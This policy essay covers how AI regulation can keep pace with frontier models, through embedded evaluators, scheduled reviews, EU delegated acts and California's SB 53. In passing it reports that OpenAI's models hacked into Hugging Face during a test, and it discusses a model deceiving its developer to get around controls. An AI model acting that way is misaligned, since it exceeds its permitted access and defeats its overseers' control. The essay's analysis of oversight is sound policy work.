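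Permanent teams would be expensive but feasible. A team of six at each of five developers would need 30 people all year, compared with an average of 15 for separate 30-day reviews and 44 for 90-day ones. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also become too sympathetic to it, or too worried about losing access to criticise it. An agency could pay evaluators itself and rotate them between companies, and a legal right of access would prevent a developer from removing them over an unwelcome finding.

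The main benefit is that a review can begin before the model is finished. Suppose a full review takes 90 days and the team starts testing unfinished versions 60 days before the final one is ready. Only 30 days of work then remain, mostly to confirm earlier results and test the safeguards customers will encounter. This requires evaluators to test models during training. Apollo's project at OpenAI comes closest to this arrangement, and its four months should be long enough to follow at least one model from training to release.

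## Writing rules that can be revised

Evaluators who work inside a company can keep up with its models, but the rules they apply may have been written several models ago. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing adaptive rules, which include a procedure and a schedule for revising them as evidence arrives. American regulators of air pollution, aircraft and medicines have used such rules for decades, with mixed results.

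### What planned reviews have achieved

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that kept old rules consistent with new knowledge. They examined 32 initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found only five in which the government had both committed in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

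They excluded more than half of the plans, either because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the plan or because the agency had not made substantive changes to existing rules. Six of the excluded plans were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, and some studied the effects but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the reports to adjust a rule.

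McCray and colleagues did not calculate how often planned reviews changed a rule. Their most developed case is the national air quality standards, which Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review every five years. The EPA completed reviews for six pollutants and changed many of the standards, tightening some and relaxing others. It adjusted the standard for airborne particles three times between 1980 and their survey, about half as often as it was scheduled to review it. The EPA also missed deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders.

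The reviews changed what the EPA regulated as well as the limits. It first regulated visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, then those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress had funded a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews. An AI regulator could similarly commission longer test tasks well before it reviews a capability threshold.

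Aviation has no fixed review cycle. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and near misses and recommends changes, and other bodies decide whether to make them. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and those bodies have carried out more than 80% of them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused officials of resisting the board's advice. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule.

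IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a conference where researchers applied the idea to newer technologies, including self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. For frontier models, the accident board is probably a better example than the five-year review, because a leading developer could release about 30 flagship models in five years. But the board can investigate only accidents it hears about, and an AI developer can keep an incident private unless the law requires a report.

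### Tools for changing a rule

Legislators can choose among several legal tools, which give the power to change a rule to different people.

| Tool | Who uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad duty in a statute, with the detail elsewhere | Legislators set the duty; an agency, companies or a standards body write the detail | The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| Delegated power | An agency changes named parts of the law within set limits | The European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold |
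| Scheduled review | An agency reports on whether a rule still works; legislators usually decide what to do | California's yearly review of definitions |
| Sunset clause | Legislators set an end date and must vote to keep the rule | Some surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises a company's trial of a product for a limited time | National AI sandboxes in the EU |
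| Emergency power | A minister, president or agency acts quickly, usually for a limited time | Temporary bans on new drugs in the United States |

A sunset clause makes legislators review a rule, but they may let a useful rule expire because they cannot agree on its replacement. Congress let three surveillance powers lapse this way in March 2020. Sunsets therefore suit restrictions better than reporting duties. If a reporting duty lapses, officials lose the evidence they would need to decide whether to restore it.

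Sandboxes help mainly with products built on AI models. Each EU country has until August 2027 to open at least one. A frontier developer does not need a sandbox to test its own model, but a regulator could use one to try out a draft rule. For example, it might ask two developers to use a new incident form for three months and see which questions they could not answer.

American drug law has a good model for an emergency power. Chemists can alter a banned drug faster than officials can complete the normal procedure for banning the new version. The Controlled Substances Act therefore lets the attorney general ban a substance for two years after 30 days' notice, with one possible extension of a year, while officials decide whether to make the ban permanent. A similar power over AI models would need a much shorter notice period, but it could keep the automatic expiry. The export controls on Fable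 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had no published criteria for when they would end, so Anthropic's customers could not tell how long they would last.

### Revising the EU's rules

The AI Act puts frontier developers' main duties in the statute but lets the Commission revise some provisions by delegated act, a legal measure that amends specified parts of the law. The Commission can change the compute threshold (Article 51(3)), the criteria for designating individual models, and the list of documents developers must keep. Requiring government approval before a release would take a new law.

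In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the digital omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended text sets out how legislators control the Commission's delegated powers:

- The existing powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end.
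- Parliament or the Council can revoke a power at any time.
- A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and together they can end it early by saying they will not object.

The Commission has not yet used its power to change the compute threshold, despite the warning from the Code's lead drafters in July 2025. The Commission, not the procedure, has caused the delay so far.

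The Code of Practice is easier to change in principle. According to the European Commission (2025), the AI Office will review it at least every two years and can propose updates sooner. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. Each new version applies only to companies that sign it, and they can withdraw at any time, so a stricter Code could lose signatories. Companies outside the Code must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office says they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

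The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, after considering the views of a board of national representatives. This saves a step when the Code changes. But formal approval could have given a code general validity across the EU, so the Commission has lost one way to extend the Code beyond its signatories.

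The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on these models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). It added detailed powers for the AI Office to enter premises, copy records and order companies to keep data, but these apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that developed the underlying model, and not to models as such.

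The omnibus's largest change was to the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in medical devices. The Act set broad duties and left much of the detail to technical standards, which were late. Legislators therefore postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Leaving detail to standards makes a law easier to update, but companies may not know how to comply until the standards exist. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by writing into the statute a simple temporary standard that applies until the full one is ready.

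The Act's scheduled reviews mostly concern AI other than frontier models. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029. The Act sets no earlier date for reviewing the compute threshold or the duties on frontier developers.

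The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. Most governments at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because the rules were too new to judge. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover this danger sufficiently but marked it for further monitoring.

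The meetings with governments took place in May and June 2025, nearly a year before the report. By July 2026 the omnibus had added two bans anyway, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators responded to a visible harm faster than the yearly review did. A review of frontier models would need more recent evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI would each have released about five flagship models in a gap that long.

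### California's disclosure law

California's law relies on companies to describe their own safety practices, which can change without an amendment to the statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives large frontier developers these duties:

- **Safety framework.** They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
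- **Release reports.** When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use.** They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
- **Incidents.** They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

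Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter release report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, OpenAI probably would not have had to report that its models hacked into Hugging Face during a test.

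The law's yearly review cannot fix this directly. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not have to cover the definition of an incident, and the department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass as a new law.

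SB 53 delegates one power over reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw that permission, which restores the state's standard without another vote in the Legislature.

The state has opened a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office's first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the department's advice. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The yearly report will contain only anonymised totals, and may contain very little because there are only a handful of large developers and the definitions are narrow.

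In their November report on carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that California's first choices will shape how it manages these risks for years. The state must decide which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports to address first. They advise California to strengthen its network of outside evaluators, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

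They call the approach "trust but verify", but verification is currently the weaker part because companies don't have to send the state the test data behind their summaries. One clause that could help requires developers that remove sensitive information from a published document to keep the full version for five years. If legislators gave a state agency the right to inspect those records, the agency could check old claims as well as new ones.

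### From a new capability to a new rule

Suppose officials notice in month 0 that models have gained a dangerous ability that current rules do not address. The table estimates when a new rule could take effect. The estimates assume that officials take three months in every case to confirm the finding and draft a response, and two months to consult on and adopt a delegated act. The other times come from the procedures and cases named. The last column assumes that a developer releases a flagship model every two months.

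| Route | Steps after the first three months | Takes effect | Flagship models released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance | Three months to consult and publish, as for the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | Month 6 | 3 |
| EU delegated act | Two months to consult and adopt; three to six for objections | Months 8 to 11 | 4 to 5 |
| Amendment to EU law | Eight months, as for the omnibus | Month 11 | 5 |
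| EU Code of Practice | Nine months of drafting, as for the first Code; one for assessment and signatures | Month 13 | 6 |
| California statute | Nine months in the Legislature and three until it takes effect, as for SB 53 | Month 15 | 7 |
| New EU law | 39 months, as for the AI Act | Month 42 | 21 |

The omnibus dates come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). BillTrack50 gives 7 January 2025 as the date SB 53 was introduced. Cal OES (2025) gives 29 September 2025 as the date it was signed and 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect.

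Guidance is the quickest option, but it can only explain a rule. The Commission could use it to clarify which computation counts towards the threshold, but not to change the threshold. Guidance can also be late. In May 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems that were due in February.

A delegated act saves less time than many people assume. If Parliament or the Council uses the full six months, a delegated act takes as long as the omnibus did. But the omnibus was unusually quick because legislators wanted to postpone the high-risk duties before the first of them began in August. The AI Act is a better guide to how long a contested new law takes. After it entered into force, the Commission had to wait another two years before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

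The first version of the Code took over nine months to write, longer than one might expect for a voluntary document. A targeted update should be easier. If drafting took three months, the new version could be ready in month 7. The AI Office has said it may propose a streamlined process, and it would be better to settle one before it needs an urgent change.

California could take longer than the table suggests. If officials noticed the ability just after the Department of Technology's yearly report and waited for the next one, the recommendation would come around month 12. A bill that then moved at the speed of SB 53 would take effect in month 24. A veto would add at least another year, as it did when the governor vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024.

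These delays also lower the triggers calculated earlier. In the hospital example, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, work on the six-month safeguard had to start at a time horizon of 61 hours. If developers wait for an eight-month delegated act before they start, the total lead time is 14 months, so officials have to begin when the horizon is about 17 hours.

Officials can avoid most of that delay by completing the legal procedure before the capability appears. A rule might make identity checks compulsory 30 days after two independent tests show that a model has reached a stated level. After the first such result, only the second test and the notice period would remain, which together might take two months. Developers would have to build the checks beforehand, so the rule should also require them to show every year that the checks work.

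This helps only with dangers that someone has foreseen. For unforeseen dangers, a government needs an emergency power that lasts long enough for one of the slower procedures to finish. A 14-day order would expire months before a delegated act could replace it, so officials would have to renew it repeatedly and justify each renewal with current evidence.

### Certainty, lobbying and democratic control

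McCray and colleagues suspect that companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing, because they plan years ahead. Agencies also have reasons to leave rules alone. A rule is harder to enforce when people expect the agency to relax it, a reversal can look like weakness, and reviewing old rules uses money the agency needs to write new ones.

A law without planned revisions can be just as unpredictable, though. The omnibus delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, but it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin. Companies that had gambled on a delay had therefore saved money compared with those that had prepared on time. Legislators could give companies more certainty by allowing changes only on fixed dates, with six months' notice and within a range stated in the law. A statute might let an agency raise or lower a compute threshold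 by up to a factor of ten, for instance, but leave larger changes to legislators.

About three flagship models come out every six months, so six months' notice suits changes to definitions and reporting forms better than urgent safeguards. Exempting existing products also gives companies certainty, but it can leave existing dangers in place. The omnibus exempts many high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A similar rule for frontier models could keep a dangerous model exempt for as long as its developer made no significant design changes.

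Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to influence a rule. A large company can send lawyers to every review, while a small charity may be able to afford only one. McCray and colleagues suggest this imbalance may be why public-interest groups have not pushed for regular reviews, even of rules they dislike. Rules written only once are also contested. McCray and colleagues note that groups on all sides typically spend heavily when an agency writes a new rule, and often spend more on challenging it in court.

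The air quality programme offers a partial remedy. Outside scientists check the EPA's summary of the evidence before officials decide whether to change the standard, so a lobbyist who wants a different standard has to argue against a published assessment. An AI regulator could copy this by having an independent panel publish its findings before the agency decides, and requiring the agency to explain any departure from them. It could also pay for public-interest groups to take part.

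Independence is harder to achieve in AI because developers hold much of the evidence and the pool of experts is small. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. A panel would need its own test results. Its members should disclose their recent employers and wait before taking jobs at companies whose rules they have reviewed.

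A review that could only tighten rules would be a poor way to learn from evidence. People who want strong safeguards may fear that reviews will weaken them, and the EPA did relax some air standards. But raising the EU's compute threshold, which would also relax a rule, might improve safety if it let 36 evaluation staff concentrate on the most dangerous models. The change would be harder to defend if the Commission made it only to spare European companies.

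Legislators can require better evidence for loosening a rule than for tightening it. The AI Act already does this for high-risk uses. The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Article 51(3) has no such test for the compute threshold. The Commission could adopt one voluntarily by listing the models that a higher threshold would release from the rules and publishing an independent assessment of their capabilities. The drawback of any such test is that unnecessary rules last longer.

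Critics object on democratic grounds that delegated powers let unelected officials make choices that belong to legislators. The EU addresses this by limiting delegation to non-essential parts of a law and letting Parliament or the Council block each change. But blocking a change takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a change with little support can still take effect if its opponents are divided or distracted.

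American legislators have less room for this kind of control. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber and must pass a law instead. More recent rulings have also made courts less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of a vague statute. A federal AI law should therefore name the definitions an agency may change, the evidence it must consider and the limits on each change.

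California leaves the final decision to elected legislators, which delays updates by a year or more. It could keep that control and act sooner by letting the Department of Technology's recommended definitions take effect for 18 months while the Legislature considers them. SB 53 took almost 12 months from introduction to effect, so legislators would normally have time to confirm or replace the new definitions. If they did nothing, the old definitions would return, and a developer that had come under the law through the update would no longer be covered.
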